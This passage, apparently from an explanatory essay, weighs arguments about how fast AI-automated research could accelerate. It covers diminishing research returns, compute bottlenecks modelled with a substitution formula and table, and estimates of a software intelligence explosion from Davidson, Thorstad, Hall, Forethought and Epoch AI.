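Most of the acceleration comes when the last tasks are automated, so even if decades of superhuman calculation had only modest effects, that is weak evidence about the effects of full automation. For the same reason, the share of research that AI does is a poor measure of acceleration. A laboratory where AI did 90% of the work could be at most ten times faster, and the speedup would be smaller if people had to check the results.

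Vinding's hardware evidence has a different weakness. It describes individual machines and components, but AI developers have avoided much of the slowdown by buying more chips and using specialised ones. Training compute has kept growing about fourfold a year, and measured AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024.

His argument about the physical economy is stronger. Electric motors and power transmission already work at around 90% efficiency, so even a brilliant engineer could not improve them much. Energy use has also tended to rise with economic output, so an economy that doubled every few months would need its power generation to grow almost as quickly. AI could therefore pass Davidson's second milestone within a few years, while economic growth took much longer to accelerate.

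### When discoveries get harder

Research may also become less productive as the easy discoveries run out. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares this to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the fish near the surface first and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, each inflation-adjusted billion dollars of pharmaceutical research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up the pace of progress only by spending far more. Thorstad expects machines to face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

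Davidson's model includes this effect, as the hundredfold rise in difficulty in his illustration shows. The question is whether AI increases research effort quickly enough to compensate. Let A be software efficiency and R the total research effort so far, and suppose that

A = R^r

where r measures the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles efficiency, and if r is 2, it quadruples it. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that twice the efficiency means twice the research effort per day. Then R grows at a rate proportional to A, or R^r. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. This is a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

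Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of total research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* draws on several areas of computing and concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which puts r above 1. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds published estimates of r both above and below 1. He says they assume efficiency grows 3× a year, whereas he guesses 10×, and he thinks using his figure would raise r several-fold. If the growth in effort stays the same, r rises only by a factor of log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1, but that would still lift many of the lower estimates above 1.

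Thorstad argues against a more extreme claim than Davidson's takeoff. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through sustained, accelerating growth. He discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity after eighteen. Thorstad points out that curves like this have failed before. In 1960, researchers fitted one to world population and projected that the population would become infinite in 2026, but birth rates fell, and the population is a little over eight billion.

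He accepts that diminishing returns may not prevent modest advances beyond current knowledge. His argument is therefore weaker against Davidson's three-year forecast, which ends when AI matches professionals, than against Davidson's prediction that AI would then far surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks in less than another year.

### Exponential compute and linear gains

Thorstad also argues that growth in computing power doesn't produce equal growth in intelligence. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, the use of compute grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If this holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would require compute to grow faster than exponentially.

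However, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale for chess and Go, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, and neither scale is a natural measure of intelligence.

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible one. METR has since published its time horizons, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. These meet his request, although they cover mainly software tasks and the length of a task isn't a measure of intelligence.

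Davidson assumes that AI needs ten thousand times as much effective compute to perform 100% of tasks as to perform 20%. In his model, exponential growth in compute therefore produces gradual gains in what AI can do, so his forecast of takeoff doesn't require intelligence to grow in proportion to compute.

### A takeoff by many AIs

If human achievement depends on millions of people working together, one machine as clever as a person should achieve little alone. John Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, accepted much of this but still expected a fast takeoff. In a paper that Sotala summarises, Hall argued that an AI would do best to specialise and trade with the rest of the economy instead of improving every part of itself. But many AIs could form an economy of their own, and he described one that grows from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade.

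Sotala explains why such AIs might stop trading with people. To an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than we do, a job that seems to take another such AI an hour would seem to take a person six weeks. The AIs would therefore prefer to hire one another for purely mental work. They would still have to order manufactured goods from people, at least at first, and the goods would take as long to make and ship as they do now.

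Hall's scenario requires less acceleration than it seems to. An AI population that grows from 30,000 to 5 billion human equivalents in ten years grows 3.3× a year, doubling about every seven months. Training compute has recently grown faster than that. If the compute available for running AI grew at a similar rate, and each human equivalent took a constant amount of it, the AI population would grow this quickly without a software intelligence explosion.

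The thousandfold speed advantage is less certain. Hall (2007) predicted in *Self-improving AI* that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run a thousand times faster on hardware of the same cost. It could then read a book in a second and produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. This assumes that hardware performance doubles every year. If it doubles every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, the gain over a decade is 16×. Software improvements could make up the difference, but these depend on the same research progress that sceptics doubt.

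Hall also argued that the scientific community has no apparent limit on what it can learn, even though each scientist does. He reasoned that if developers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the whole community. This is a good answer to Vinding's point that humans succeed collectively, since nothing prevents machines from doing so too, but it doesn't address Vinding's point about energy and factories. Hall wondered whether a faster machine of average human intelligence would simply get a lot of work done, while one with the intelligence of a research scientist might improve itself exponentially.

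### A formula for bottlenecks

Economists have a standard formula for how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research, and L is research labour, whether human or artificial. All three start at 1. α is the weight given to compute, which Forethought sets at 0.5, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, adding labour without adding compute eventually stops helping. As L grows without limit, L^ρ falls towards zero, and with K fixed at 1, Y approaches α^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.5 that is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so even unlimited research labour could make progress only four times faster.

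The table shows the speed-up for several amounts of labour. Going from 20,000 researchers to Davidson's 100 million is a 5,000-fold increase, and Vinding imagined a millionfold one.

| ρ | 10× labour | 5,000× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2× | 71× | 1,000× | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0× | 29× | 109× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 14× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 5.2× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
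| −0.5 | 2.3× | 3.9× | 4.0× | 4× |

Small differences in ρ hardly matter while AI adds the equivalent of a few research teams, but they matter a great deal once it supplies millions of researchers. At ρ = −0.5, Davidson's 100 million copies do little better than 10 million would (3.9× against 3.7×). His 2023 model used about this value and still produced a short takeoff, because compute keeps growing in his simulation. A low ceiling on the gains from adding researchers is a much bigger problem for a software intelligence explosion, in which compute is fixed.

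The ceiling is very sensitive to α, which Forethought treats as less important than ρ. With ρ at −0.2, raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the ceiling from 32× to 4.2×, and reducing α to 0.25 raises the ceiling to 1,024×. In a competitive market, α corresponds to compute's initial share of research spending, so a company that spent three times as much on research compute as on researchers would have an α of about 0.75. For such a company, even Forethought's fairly optimistic values of ρ could imply a low ceiling.

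### Forethought's case for a weak bottleneck

Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI analysts who doubted a software intelligence explosion used an estimate from American manufacturing, about −0.4, which gives a ceiling near 6×. Forethought thinks the right value for AI research is more likely between −0.2 and 0.

One reason is that the ratio of labour to capital in the economic data often varies by only about a factor of two, whereas full automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well this month, but it may be able to in ten years. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days. This is a good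 reason to distrust −0.4, but it doesn't establish any other value.

The economic estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. That is a large effect, but eight people's guesses about their own profession are weak evidence.

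Forethought also argues that research needs experiments, not compute itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and that efficiency doesn't increase the number of those. Forethought answers that progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though laboratories could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size because the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

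The reply is less convincing if Gundlach and colleagues are right that larger runs produced much of the measured progress. Efficiency could then have kept rising even if researchers were finding fewer new methods. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho also cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work well at small scale but fail at large scale. If so, small experiments will often give misleading results, however many an AI can run.

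Forethought's most important arguments are that unlimited talent, using today's chips, could optimise every part of the software, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. It could also look for improvements that need few experiments, such as better tools for existing models. Only one of these approaches has to work. Forethought therefore considers a ceiling below 10× implausible and is doubtful about one below 30×. These are judgements, and Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling.

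Forethought also says that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But under the formula, the results already differ when labour has grown 1,000-fold, with progress 32× faster at ρ = 0 and 10× faster at ρ = −0.2.

Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. It defines an explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance to something similar, so their estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. How much research would have to speed up depends on the current rate of progress. It would have to go five times faster on average if effective compute now grows 10× a year from software alone, and more than ten times faster if it grows 3× a year. A 6× limit on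 the speedup would therefore rule out an explosion at the 3× rate, but wouldn't by itself rule one out at the 10× rate.

### If training runs can't get bigger

The bottleneck formula covers compute for experiments, but scale-dependent improvements also require compute for training. Developers need larger training runs to get the full benefit of methods they already have. Forethought estimates a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 with growing compute, but only a 155-fold gain with training runs held at 10^18 FLOP. These estimates imply that holding compute constant removes about half the progress on a logarithmic scale.

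The later version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues would change the exact totals, because it puts the Transformer's advantage in 2017 at about 77× instead of the 91× that Forethought used. If estimates of r used only the remaining half of the progress, r would also fall by about half. That would nearly cancel the increase from assuming progress of 10× a year instead of 3×. This is only suggestive, because Ho's 10× includes post-training and better data, and nobody has measured how much those gains depend on scale.

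Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, so AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would need to find several more inventions of that importance.

Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he used to think, but he sees ways it could still happen. AI researchers might discover a method that gives large gains at the current scale, or many methods whose small gains add up. He suspects both are hard, because otherwise people would have found such methods already. But people have not had millions of tireless researchers looking for them. If larger runs open up new kinds of improvement, as Forethought suggests, there might also be far more to discover in a software intelligence explosion that began after training runs reached 10^32 FLOP than in one that began at 10^27.

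Better data could also allow progress without larger runs. Ho suggests that AI systems might improve one another just by building better practice environments. This seems plausible for programming and mathematics, though generating and testing attempts also takes compute. It seems less plausible where feedback has to come from patients or factories. Some data improvements also become less useful as runs grow. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps small training runs but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.
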